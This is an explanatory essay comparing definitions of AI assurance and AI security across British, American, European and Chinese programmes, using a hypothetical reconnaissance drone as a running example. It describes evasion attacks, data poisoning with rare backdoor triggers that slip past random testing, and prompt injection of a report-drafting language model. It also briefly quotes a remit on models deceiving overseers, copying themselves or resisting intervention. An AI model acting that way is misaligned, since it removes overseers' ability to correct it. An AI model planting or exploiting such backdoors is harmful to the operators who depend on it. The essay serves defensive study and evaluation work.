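# AI assurance and AI security: what the two terms mean and how government and defence programmes divide them

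## Where the two terms come from

AI assurance is the work of producing and reviewing evidence to justify confidence that an AI system will do what its users intend without unacceptable risk. AI security is the work of protecting an AI system, its data and its model from deliberate attack. British and American defence bodies do both, often in different offices, but they divide the two differently. This is partly because computer security specialists and safety engineers used the word "assurance" to mean different things before anyone applied it to AI.

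### A drone that labels vehicles

A surveillance drone, for example, flies over an area and sends pictures to an operator on the ground. Software on board finds each vehicle and labels it as a car, lorry or armoured vehicle. The part that chooses the label is a model, a mathematical function that takes an image and returns an answer.

To train the model, the developers collect thousands of aerial pictures in which people have already labelled the vehicles. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called model weights, until its labels mostly match the human ones. The algorithm uses a loss function, a formula that scores how bad each error is, and someone has to choose that formula. If it scores all errors equally, calling an armoured vehicle a lorry counts as no worse than calling a lorry a car, though the operator would consider the first error worse. Dstl's *Assurance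 of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a primer from the British Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, gives the civilian example of a system that reads road signs, which should above all avoid mistaking a stop sign for a 50 mph limit.

In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a requirement through the design to particular lines of code and read them to see what the program will do. The drone's code contains only general arithmetic instructions, which would work equally well for recognising cats. Everything specific to armoured vehicles is in the model's weights, which no one wrote and which mean little to a person reading them one by one. The training data are the nearest thing to a detailed specification, but Dstl points out that they express the requirements only imprecisely. An engineer who finds a fault also cannot fix it by correcting a particular line.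 Confidence in the drone therefore has to come from how the team built the model and from testing it.

Engineers divide testing into verification, which checks a system against its stated requirements, and validation, which checks it against what the user actually needs. If the drone's specification requires the right label for 95 of every 100 vehicles in an agreed set of test pictures, verification means running the pictures through the system and counting the correct labels. The drone could pass and still fail validation if the operator is looking for vehicles parked under trees and the specification left them out. Usage varies, and *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) adopts a definition in which validation is also a check against "specified requirements", so neither check would catch a gap in the specification.

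Test results also hold only under certain conditions. A system's operating scope, which British policy calls the operational design domain, is the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to work and have shown that it does. For the drone, it might be daylight, clear air and farmland in summer. Dstl gives the example of a vehicle designed for American interstates, which nobody should expect to handle British country roads. Similarly, a drone trained on summer fields shouldn't be expected to work over snow. Developers should also provide a way to detect when the system has left its scope and a safe response for when it does. This is difficult because people want autonomous systems precisely for situations that no one foresaw.

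An assurance case brings this together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true. The claim for the drone might be that it labels vehicles well enough for patrol work within its operating scope. This claim depends on narrower ones, for instance that the people who labelled the training pictures got them right, that none of the test pictures were used in training, and that the small computer on board gives the same answers as the large one used for training. Each claim needs its own evidence, which may concern the process (how the team worked) or the product (how the drone performed). Dstl also wants developers to look for evidence against their own claim, and suspects that a team that finds none has not looked hard enough.

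### Four ways to attack it

The drone could fail in any of these respects by accident or because an enemy attacks it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies the possible attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and four of them are relevant here.

An evasion attack alters a model's input, without changing the model itself, so that the model gives the wrong output. For example, an enemy might change the appearance of an armoured vehicle so that a drone labels it a lorry, though a person looking at the same picture may notice nothing odd. Researchers have altered stop signs so that models classified them as speed limit signs.

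Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. An attacker who controls some of the training pictures adds to them or changes them so that the finished model misbehaves. Poisoning can be used to plant a backdoor, which some programmes call a Trojan. This is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The drone labels everything correctly until a vehicle carries a certain mark, and then it reports that vehicle as a car. Dstl warns that an attacker needs to change only a small amount of data to achieve this. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, because otherwise the model's everyday performance would suffer and its users would become suspicious. This rarity also makes backdoors hard to find by testing, since a drone with one may well still label 95 vehicles out of 100 correctly.

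Prompt injection targets language models, so suppose the drone's ground station uses one to draft a daily report from the drone's labels and outside messages. In a prompt injection, the attacker places text where the model will read it, and the model follows the instructions in that text, perhaps leaving one road out of the report. The model is vulnerable because it receives the designer's instructions and the outsider's text joined together.

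### Assurance as a part of security

The term "assurance" had an exact meaning in computer security forty years ago. In October 1967, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, took up the new problem of people at remote terminals sharing computers that held classified information. After nearly two decades of studies and prototypes, the US Department of Defense (1985) made its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, better known as the Orange Book, mandatory for its own evaluations of systems that handle such information.

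The Orange Book has two sorts of requirement. Security features are things the computer does, such as checking who a user is, refusing a secret file to someone without clearance and keeping a log. Assurance requirements concern the grounds for believing that those features are present and work. Assurance in this sense means only confidence "that the security policy has been implemented correctly". Evaluators placed systems in four divisions, from D (lowest) to A (highest). Lower-rated systems got most of their assurance from testing, and those near the top got most of theirs from increasingly rigorous analysis of the design.

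The scheme drew on an idea from a 1972 report to the US Air Force by James P. Anderson's consulting company, which was that a computer should have a mechanism that checks every attempt by a user's program to reach data. The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The Department of Defense asked developers for a "convincing argument" that the mechanism had the first two properties, and did not expect the argument to be entirely formal. This was close to an assurance case, although the top-level claim was only about controlling access to information.

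The drone's model cannot meet the third condition, because no one can isolate a small part of it that decides what counts as an armoured vehicle and examine that part exhaustively. The Pentagon's evaluators had already met a milder form of this problem in systems whose makers had added security later. The protective mechanism was spread through most of each system, so evaluators had to rely on test results. They conceded that no test of anything so complex could be exhaustive, and they kept such systems in the lower classes.

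The later Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, also separates features from assurance. Government bodies from twelve countries contributed to the current edition, which defines assurance as "grounds for confidence" that a product meets its security functional requirements (Common Criteria, 2022). A separate part of the standard sets out seven evaluation assurance levels (Common Criteria, 2022). At level 1, evaluators test the product against its documentation and can do so without the developer's help. Level 4 is the highest that a manufacturer is likely to be able to afford for an existing product line. Level 7 requires formal verification of the design and is so far practical only for products with a narrow security function. A higher level means that evaluators have more evidence and have examined the product more closely, but not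 necessarily that the product has more protective functions. If the drone's radio had an encryption unit with a level 4 certificate, a buyer could use the certificate to judge how thoroughly evaluators had examined the encryption, but not whether the drone can recognise a lorry.

The Pentagon then extended the word's meaning further. In October 2002 it issued a directive entitled "Information Assurance", and it used that name for protecting its computers and networks for more than a decade. *Information assurance* meant "measures that protect and defend information and information systems", according to *DoD Instructions Lead to Change in Cybersecurity Term* (2014), a notice published that August as the Pentagon was dropping the name. Assurance, which in the Orange Book had meant confidence in the protection, now meant the protection itself. Encrypting the drone's radio link would have counted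 as information assurance whether or not anyone had evidence that the encryption worked.

On 14 March 2014, the Department of Defense's chief information officer, Teresa Takai, replaced the term "information assurance" with "cybersecurity" in *Cybersecurity* (2014), an instruction to all the department's components. The stated reason was that the new term covered more, including preventing damage to computers and restoring them. Even after an update in 2019, the instruction still listed a manual called "Information Assurance Workforce Improvement Program" among its references. An official trained on such manuals might understandably take "AI assurance" to mean keeping hackers out of AI.

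### Assurance as a case for safety

Safety engineers worry instead that the machine will hurt someone without anyone intending it. They call their assurance case a safety case, in which they argue that the machine is acceptably safe for a given use. How much evidence they need depends on the risk, which Dstl breaks down into the likelihood of a failure, its consequences, and the exposure, meaning how many machines are in use and for how long. A few drones on a brief trial may need much less assurance than airliners that cross the Atlantic for years.

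Engineers often express such risks as a probability of failure per flying hour. This works well for occasional faults, such as a camera breaking down, but much less well for attacks, because an enemy can study the drone, find an image it gets wrong and use that image every time.

The usual remedies rest on the same assumption. Aircraft flight control systems run several channels that do the same job and compare their results, so that a fault in one stands out. A designer could likewise fit the drone with two models and have it report a vehicle as unknown whenever they disagree. This works well against a random fault in one model. But if the developers trained both models on the same pictures, and an attacker had poisoned those pictures, the models could agree on the wrong label. Dstl lists shared training data among the weaknesses to look for when there are adversaries, whereas an engineer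 who considered only accidents would have less reason to check for it.

The two traditions also differ on whether assurance is a guarantee. In 1985 the Department of Defense wrote of "guaranteeing or providing confidence", as if the two were nearly the same. Dstl insists that assurance guarantees neither trustworthiness nor safety. Dstl's weaker claim is surely the right one for a trained model, because the stronger claim relied on a mechanism small enough to check completely, and a trained model is too large for that.

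### The word reaches AI

Both meanings passed into work on AI within about a year of each other. In *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, Shipp, Clouse and colleagues (2020) follow the security meaning. They worked for the US Army, the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, though the paper gives their own views. They describe a working group on attacks against AI and write that defences against such attacks "will help provide the necessary assurance". They want assured AI to be safe and reliable as well as secure, but the group's three opening topics all concern attackers, and they treat the subject as a natural branch of cybersecurity.

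A year later, Batarseh and colleagues reviewed more than 200 papers and based their definition of AI assurance on validation and verification instead. An assured system's results should be "valid, verified, data-driven, trustworthy and explainable to a layman", and also ethical, unbiased and fair. The definition does not mention attackers, though the survey briefly mentions attacks on neural networks. They add that people have rarely applied the term "assurance" to conventional software. The Orange Book, which the Pentagon made a standard in 1985, the first year their survey covers, is a counterexample. Their search for work on AI would not have found a standard for operating systems, but the mistake suggests that one tradition knew little of the other.

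Dstl's primer combines safety and security. It includes both inputs caused by faults, such as pictures from a faulty camera, and inputs caused by attacks among those that a system should expect in service. The assurance case has to deal with both, so it covers work that a traditional safety engineer might have left to the security department: securing the training data, searching the finished model for backdoors, and red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker.

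Security specialists do not always include failures that happen without an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues expressly leave out the flaws that cause them, such as inaccuracy. Suppose the drone reports an armoured vehicle as a lorry. They would classify the error as an evasion attack if the enemy's paintwork caused it, but would leave it out if the cause was fog. The operator, who sees only the label, cannot tell which it was.

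## Competing definitions of AI assurance and AI security

Fog and a pattern painted by an enemy can both make a drone show its operator the same wrong label for a vehicle. There are several definitions of assurance and security, and the ones a programme uses determine which office has to deal with each error. The definitions differ further over theft. If a thief copies the model's weights from the developer's server, the drone goes on labelling vehicles exactly as before, so no test of its performance would reveal the theft, but the thief has a copy to study or sell. A useful definition should settle who is responsible for dealing with fog, painted patterns and stolen models.

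### Assurance as confidence in a claim

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, the international standard on systems and software assurance, defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence in a claim. An official who trusts the drone only because its supplier has a good reputation has no assurance in this sense. The definition is easy to reuse because the claim can be about anything, including the drone's accuracy or the secrecy of its weights, but someone still has to choose the claims. If the developers claim only that the drone labels vehicles correctly in clear daylight, they can write a complete and honest assurance case without addressing fog, paint or the fact that the weights are stored on an unprotected server.

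The definition used by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, leaves developers less freedom. NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024) borrows the phrase "justified confidence" from MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, which took it from the international standards. But NTIA requires confidence that the system "operates in context in a trustworthy fashion and as claimed", so a developer cannot satisfy the definition by claiming very little. If an army plans to fly the drone over northern Europe in November, fog is part of the context whether or not the developers mentioned it. NTIA also allows for both approaches in audits, where an auditor may check only the developer's claims or may assess how trustworthy the system is regardless of them.

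MITRE describes assurance as a process that continues throughout a system's life, whereas NTIA describes it as the product of such work. The difference matters to buyers because a supplier can show that it followed a process even when the results were poor. Buyers who ask for the evidence this work produced can read it and reject it.

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), which is guidance for companies and other organisations, defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. To measure the drone, a team would collect data on how it performs in different conditions. To evaluate it, they would compare the results with a benchmark, such as a maximum error rate in fog. They would then communicate the findings to the people who must decide whether to rely on the drone. The UK government traces the word "assurance" to accountancy,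 and communication may be part of the definition because an audit is of little use to shareholders who never see it. Communication is awkward for a defence body, because a full report on which painted patterns fool the drone would help the enemy at least as much as the operator.

Security has two roles in this guidance. "Safety, Security and Robustness" is one of five principles that companies can use assurance to put into practice, so assurance ought to include evidence about painted patterns. But none of the six assurance techniques the government describes, from risk assessment to formal verification, involves attacking the system. The government also calls safe and secure data and systems a "key baseline requirement", and refers readers to the National Cyber Security Centre and its Cyber Essentials certificate. It may well be harder to steal weights from an organisation that earns the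 certificate, but the certificate gives a buyer no evidence of how the model responds to a painted vehicle, and the guidance doesn't make clear who should find out.

Batarseh and colleagues base their definition on two "pillars", the data and the algorithm, but they want people to judge the results at the level of the whole system, where it makes a decision or acts. The definition fits the fog example well, because an engineer would find that none of the training pictures showed fog and add some that did. It does not fit the theft, because the qualities it requires, such as validity and fairness, belong to a system's outcomes and learning, which the theft does not change. The painted pattern is a borderline case because the definition does not include attackers, but the survey calls "adversarial targeting" critical to the assurance of neural networks, the kind of model that a drone would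 probably use.

They also describe a process "ensuring" that outcomes are good, which is a stronger word than "confidence". Taken literally, this means that a team could not carry out assurance and conclude that the drone was unfit for use, because the process would not have ensured a good outcome. Under the British government's definition, a well-supported report that the drone fails in fog would be good assurance. The British wording is more useful here because a buyer most needs an assessor who is free to give bad news.

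### Security as resistance to attack

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI security as a system's resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. Defenders must preserve three properties long used in computer security. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read protected information, integrity means that nobody alters anything without permission, and availability means that the system works when authorised people need it. A security problem has three elements: an asset worth attacking, an adversary and a vulnerability. If a thief steals a model's weights from a poorly protected server, the weights are the asset, the thief is the adversary and the server's poor protection is the vulnerability.

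No adversary causes fog, so Lin and colleagues would classify the error it causes under AI safety, which they define as avoiding *unintended* harm. They show why the difference matters with an example about sending messages, which also applies to the drone's radio link. Suppose the drone sends the label "armoured vehicle" to the ground station. Radio noise might corrupt the message, so the drone also sends a checksum, a short number calculated from the message using a public formula. The ground station applies the same formula to the message it receives and rejects the message if the result doesn't match the checksum.

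The checksum catches noise but does not stop an enemy, who can replace the message with "car", apply the same public formula and send the new checksum with it. To stop this, the drone needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key as well as the message. An enemy without the key cannot produce the right code for the false label. Both methods aim to show that the message arrived unchanged, but evidence that a method catches noise does not show that it would stop an enemy.

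The comparison is less reassuring for the model itself. Cryptography can protect the radio link and the file of weights, but it can't protect against paint that disguises an armoured vehicle as a lorry. The camera passes the model an image of the disguised vehicle just as it would an image of a real lorry, and a real lorry has no secret key to distinguish it.

It is also unclear which of the three properties the painted pattern violates. The enemy has read nothing secret and has not disabled the drone. The drone's picture of the painted vehicle is accurate, and its weights are unchanged. The pattern violates integrity only if integrity includes giving correct answers as well as keeping files unaltered. Lin and colleagues count evasion among the attacks AI security covers, but a programme that adopted their three properties and read "integrity" narrowly could exclude evasion unintentionally.

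They also cite an earlier definition by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, in which security means being "resilient to technical interference", such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. The painted pattern fits this definition less well because the enemy never touches the drone. Source code leaks are also a better example for ordinary software than for a trained model, whose value lies mostly in its weights.

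Misuse is harder to classify. Lin and colleagues divide safety from security by intent, and they put deliberate misuse under security. Their example is an attacker who uses prompt injection to get past a language model's safety filters and make it write malicious code. But someone could also misuse the drone without overcoming any defences, by buying it and using it to follow a neighbour's car. This is a security matter by the test of intent, because the buyer intends harm. It isn't one by the formal definition, because nobody has attacked the drone, which is working perfectly. Bengio and colleagues put malicious use under safety instead.

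### Security as protection from people who use AI

Ministers often use "AI security" to mean protecting the public and the state from misuse of AI. The British government mainly had this meaning in mind when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, although the institute's work has never matched it exactly.

The institute began on 2 November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, whose job was to test the most advanced models. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced that it would explore "all the risks", from social harms onwards. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that set out its remit, states plainly: "Both AI safety and security are in scope." It gives four priorities for testing:

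- capabilities that could help malicious users, for instance with cybercrime or chemical and biological weapons
- effects on society, including biased outputs, discrimination and loss of privacy
- the safety and security of the systems themselves, including whether attackers could break a model's safeguards or exploit poorly protected weights
- loss of control, in which a model deceives the people overseeing it, copies itself or resists their attempts to intervene

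The remit thus included security in the sense that Lin and colleagues use, and it covered stolen models. The institute might also develop "assurance methods" for checking whether AI systems complied with regulations. But the UK government did not intend the institute to declare any system safe, and gave it no responsibility for release decisions. Its test results could serve as evidence in an assurance case that someone else would have to make.

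On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as weapons development, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the 2023 policy paper, which listed bias among the subjects for testing. Kyle may have meant that the teams would continue their current projects, but the published remit had narrowed.

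Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that his department was dealing with the excluded subjects through other initiatives. These included "work on AI assurance", which he described as making sure that the economy adopted AI safely and responsibly. Kyle thus treated assurance as one of the programmes that handle what the security institute does not. He also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves", as well as from malicious users, so the "security" institute was still concerned with loss of control, which needs no human attacker. The institute's subjects were linked by how much harm they could do to the country, whatever the cause.

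The government has since moved the institute again. In July, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that the institute would join the Cabinet Office and that other departments would take over the science department's functions. The announcement did not mention AI assurance. In October, the minister for AI gave the institute a significant role in shaping a shared understanding of technical standards, in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). This brings the institute closer to assurance again, since the UK government wrote in 2024 that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". The AI Security Institute still wants advanced AI to be "safe, secure and beneficial". Its featured research includes a study of how AI models persuade people, a subject that the 2023 paper listed under both misuse and effects on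 society.

The American institute dropped "safety" from its name but did not add "security". NIST established it as the US AI Safety Institute at President Biden's direction. NIST's 2024 strategic vision gave the institute two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

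The center's new remit covers security in more than one sense. The center is to help develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, which would include defences against painted patterns and theft. It also tests whether models have capabilities that threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons, and looks for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI. The US Department of Commerce also gave it commercial and diplomatic duties, including resisting foreign regulation that it considers unnecessary. The remit doesn't obviously cover an ordinary error in fog, though one might come up in the center's general assessments of what AI systems can do.

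### Which term contains the other

Official schemes also differ on whether security is part of assurance or assurance is part of security, and NIST has published one of each kind. Its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI, lists the traits of trustworthy AI. As quoted by NTIA, one of the seven entries is "secure and resilient", and the others cover topics such as reliability, safety, transparency, privacy and fairness. If the drone's assurance team worked from this list, it would ask the security staff for evidence about paint and theft and put that alongside the results of its own tests in fog.

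NIST's catalogue of security controls reverses this. A control is a safeguard, such as a rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights. Assurance means confidence that the controls are in place and working, much as it did in the Orange Book. An assessor would check that the server refuses a copying request from one person alone. The assessor would not check how well the drone sees in fog, because no access rule improves that. A contract that required only "assurance in line with NIST guidance" could therefore mean either of two quite different jobs, and the supplier would have good reason to choose the smaller one.

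The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper that EU defence ministries approved in December 2024, takes the broad view much further. In an annex, the agency's working group lists 45 properties of trustworthy military AI, defines nearly all of them and suggests ways to measure many. Only three come under security: confidentiality, data integrity and availability.

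The working group defines data integrity narrowly, as data staying unaltered and uncorrupted while people collect, store and process them. One suggested check is to calculate a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, when training ends, and have the drone recalculate it before each use and compare the two. This would reveal whether anyone had altered the weights, but it would not detect the painted pattern, which doesn't change them. The group puts resistance to such inputs under reliability, where it also suggests testing performance on data somewhat different from the training data, such as pictures taken in light fog. It classes both reliability and robustness as general engineering properties, and for robustness it suggests simulating attacks. If a ministry gave its security office only the properties listed under security, someone else would have to test for deliberate deception.

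Model theft falls under both security and safety. It breaches confidentiality, which is a security property. But the European Defence Agency also lists a property called "AI self-protection" under safety, and this includes preventing disclosure and reverse engineering (working out how a system operates from a finished copy). The agency suggests no metric for self-protection or any other safety property.

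Even where there is a metric, it may not suit an adversary. The agency measures availability with a standard formula:

Availability = mean time to failure / (mean time to failure + mean time to recovery)

If the drone's software runs for an average of 99 hours before it fails and takes an hour to restore, its availability is 99 / (99 + 1), or 99%. Like a failure rate per flying hour, this figure is useful for assessing accidental faults. But an enemy who can crash the software at will would do so when the drone is most needed, such as while armoured vehicles are crossing a bridge, so high average availability would be of little help to the operator.

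### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which creates a different difficulty for Chinese engineers. Zhao (2026), of Wuhan University's school of cyber science, argues in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "not all *anquan* is the same") that this ambiguity leads to worse engineering as well as awkward translation. Zhao adopts a distinction from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, in which safety concerns harm that a system does to its environment and security concerns harm that the environment does to the system. If the drone's wrong label sends a patrol towards an armoured column, that is a safety failure. The enemy's paint and the thief are security problems because they threaten the drone.

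Zhao describes a hypothetical safety case for a self-driving car, in which the developers claim that they have dealt with every dangerous situation they identified. An attacker then bypasses the check on software updates and installs one that changes a threshold in the car's perception system. The attack is a security matter, but it defeats the safety claim. If the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may ask only whether the developers searched thoroughly for hazards, and not who might attack the car or what evidence shows that the update check works. The argument is plausible, but Zhao does not report a real review that failed this way.

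Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* for security. In public administration, *anbao* already suggests guarding people and property. A more familiar alternative, *anfang*, makes Chinese speakers think of burglar alarms and surveillance cameras. The strongest objection is that *anquan* already appears in the titles of laws and national standards, including China's Cybersecurity Law and Data Security Law. Zhao would leave those titles unchanged and have authors add the new term in their explanations, so that it can spread if people find it useful.

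"AI assurance" has no settled Chinese translation. Zhao knows of no widely accepted equivalent in China's 2022 national standard on AI terminology, and provisionally uses *baozhang*. Zhao explains the word as including measuring, evaluating and communicating claims about a system, which is close to the British government's definition.

Zhao cites the renaming of the British institute as proof that English speakers distinguish safety from security, but it also shows how easily they can move the same work from one category to the other. Research into whether criminals could use AI to make weapons is safety work if the test is the direction of the harm, because the AI harms the outside world, but security work if the test is intent, as it is for Lin and colleagues. A separate word for security would make it easier to ask Zhao's question about the car, but people would still have to agree on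 which test to use.

### The three failures side by side

The table shows whether each definition of assurance or security covers the failure. Some definitions are loose enough that another reader could reasonably change an entry.

| Definition | Fog | Painted pattern | Stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance as justified confidence in a claim (ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1) | If a claim covers fog | If a claim covers deception | If a claim covers secrecy |
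| Assurance as confidence in trustworthy operation (NTIA) | Yes, if fog is part of the context | Yes, as part of "secure and resilient" | Yes, as part of "secure and resilient" |
| Assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating (UK government) | Yes | In principle, but with no technique for it | As a baseline, with referral to cyber security specialists |
| Assurance of data and algorithm (Batarseh and colleagues) | Yes | Partly | No |
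| Assurance as confidence in security controls (NIST's catalogue) | No | Only if a control deals with it | Yes |
| Security as resilience to intentional attack (Lin and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Security as resilience to technical interference (Bengio and colleagues) | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Security as protection from misuse of AI (British institute's 2025 focus) | No | No | Only if the thief could do serious harm with the model |
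| Security of AI systems (US center's 2025 remit) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Security properties (European Defence Agency) | No, under reliability | No, under reliability and robustness | Yes, and also under safety |
| *Anquan* in current Chinese usage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Anbao* as Zhao proposes it | No | Yes | Yes |

Fog causes the least disagreement, because only the Chinese word for security, which also means safety, covers it. Theft is a problem mainly for definitions of assurance that consider only a system's outputs. For the last case in the British row of the table, the type of model stolen also matters. A model that distinguishes lorries from armoured vehicles would be valuable to the army facing the drone but of little use to a criminal. A model that could help to design a weapon would be dangerous to the public whoever obtained it.

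The painted pattern is the problem most likely to end up with no one responsible for it, because it causes a wrong answer, which seems like a matter for accuracy testers, but is also an attack, which seems like a matter for security staff. In a ministry whose assurance team follows the British guidance and whose security team follows the European list, the assurance team could treat protection against attacks as a baseline requirement and refer the pattern to security. The security team would find that the weights matched their hash and that nobody had broken into the server, and could refer it back as a reliability problem. The drone would then still misidentify the armoured vehicle as a lorry, even though both teams had followed their instructions.

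## Why each kind of claim depends on the other

The two teams in that ministry could follow their instructions and still miss the painted vehicle because they had collected evidence for different claims. Each team also relied on something only the other could check.

### The two claims

The accuracy testers make a behaviour claim. They claim that when inputs come from the operating scope, the probability of failure is at most some small number, which engineers usually write as ε (epsilon):

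Pr(failure on x) ≤ ε, where x is a random input from the operating scope

For the drone, x is a picture of a vehicle and a failure is a wrong label. If ε is 0.001, the testers claim that the drone mislabels no more than one vehicle in 1,000 on average.

Choosing "random" inputs requires a decision about how often each kind of input occurs. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), a team that included two Dstl researchers, set this out in an operational profile. The profile gives every possible input its probability of being the next one the system receives. If a fifth of the vehicles on a patrol route stand under trees, a fifth of the random inputs should show vehicles under trees. The same drone could satisfy the claim on that route but fail to satisfy it on a more wooded one.

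The security staff make a security claim, which is that the probability of failure stays at most ε even if a specified attacker takes the worst action available:

max over a in A of Pr(failure on x when the attacker does a) ≤ ε

Here A is the set of actions open to the attacker, such as repainting vehicles or adding 50 pictures to the training data. The claim has no definite meaning until someone specifies A. Since an attacker can always do nothing, the security claim implies the behaviour claim with the same ε, but the converse doesn't hold.

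Suppose that vehicles in the area carry 1,000 equally common paint schemes and the drone mislabels only the vehicles painted in one of those schemes. Its average failure rate is 1 in 1,000, so the behaviour claim holds. An enemy who discovers that scheme and paints every armoured vehicle with it can make the drone mislabel all of them. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* about a fault that accidents would trigger one time in a million, but that an attacker who controls the cause can trigger every time. They also find that safety researchers usually minimise an average loss over a fixed distribution of inputs, while security researchers minimise the largest loss an adversary can inflict.

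The average case and the worst case coincide when the attacker can't influence the failures, as with a drone on a guarded test range or a camera that breaks down at random whatever the enemy does. They also coincide when the attacker can influence the inputs but none of the inputs they can produce causes an error. Trained models rarely meet this second condition, and Dong and colleagues doubt that anyone can often achieve it.

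Some researchers therefore aim for something in between. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) train models to cope with most small disturbances of an input, because training against the worst disturbance can be too conservative and reduce ordinary accuracy. Dong and colleagues measure the proportion of disturbances that cause errors, because every practical application involves accepting some risk. This approach is reasonable for mud on the lens or noise in the camera, which occur regardless of the model's weaknesses, but it is much less reassuring against an enemy, who needs only one disturbance that causes an error.

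### What 3,000 trials can show

Suppose the developers have improved the drone, and an evaluator shows it 3,000 vehicles drawn at random from the operating scope. It labels all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)^3,000. The evaluator looks for the value of p that would make the run only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

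If n independent trials produce no failures, the evaluator can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For example, 3,000 trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 0.1%.

Drug companies use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in their trials, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. The same arithmetic gives a discouraging result for self-driving cars, which would have to travel 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* attributes this figure, which is 3 divided by the target rate, to researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation.

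The trials must be independent. If the 3,000 pictures came from 30 flights, each circling a single vehicle for 100 pictures, the evaluator might have closer to 30 trials, and the bound would be about 3/30, or 10%. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), in advice to the Pentagon's evaluators, adds that the test data must represent the conditions of use and that the developers must not have seen the data. A developer who has seen the pictures can tune the model to them, deliberately or not, and the measured error rate will be too low.

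The drone and its use must also stay the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) points out that RAND's argument assumes this about the car and the way people drive it. For the drone, the assumption fails if the developers retrain the model or an enemy begins to paint vehicles to fool it.

### A backdoor in the tested drone

Now suppose that an attacker poisoned the training data and planted a backdoor, and that its trigger is a mark found by chance on one vehicle in a million. The probability that at least one of the 3,000 test vehicles carries the mark is

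1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3,000 ≈ 0.3%

If the drone makes no other errors, it has about a 99.7% chance of passing the trials. The evaluator would need about 3 million trials to have a 95% chance of encountering the trigger at least once, and more if the attacker had chosen a rarer mark.

The evaluator's behaviour claim is still true of a drone with a backdoor as long as nobody uses the backdoor, because a failure on one random vehicle in a million is far below the 0.1% bound. But an attacker who planted a backdoor probably intends to use it.

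Better sampling methods help only up to a point. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, explain that n random samples will almost always miss a failure much rarer than 1 in n. The evaluator therefore can't tell a probability of one in ten billion from a far smaller one. They studied outputs that small language models produced between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, and ran each model about 4 billion times on random inputs to establish the true rates. Methods that searched for inputs likely to cause the output gave better estimates than random sampling with only about 65,000 runs. But these methods may miss a failure if the inputs that cause it are hard to find, and someone who designs a backdoor has every reason to hide them.

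*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), an older paper, reported stronger results. Its researchers trained a model to predict which starting conditions would make a system fail, then used the predictions to choose tests. Random testing needed 198 times as many trials to find failures in one case and 3,100 times as many in another. This method should work well for failures that build up gradually, such as a drone becoming less accurate as fog thickens. A backdoor may give no such warning, because a vehicle with a mark that almost matches the trigger can still get the correct label.

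A committee advising the US Air Force concluded in the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) that testing for every possible trigger is intractable. It recommended making backdoors hard to plant and monitoring systems in service for a drop in performance. Evaluators could activate a simulated backdoor to check that the monitor detects it. Monitoring is useful against an attack that makes the drone generally worse, but a backdoor that hides one column of vehicles might barely change the drone's average performance. Tools that search the model itself for backdoors could supplement the monitor.

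### When some of the inputs are hostile

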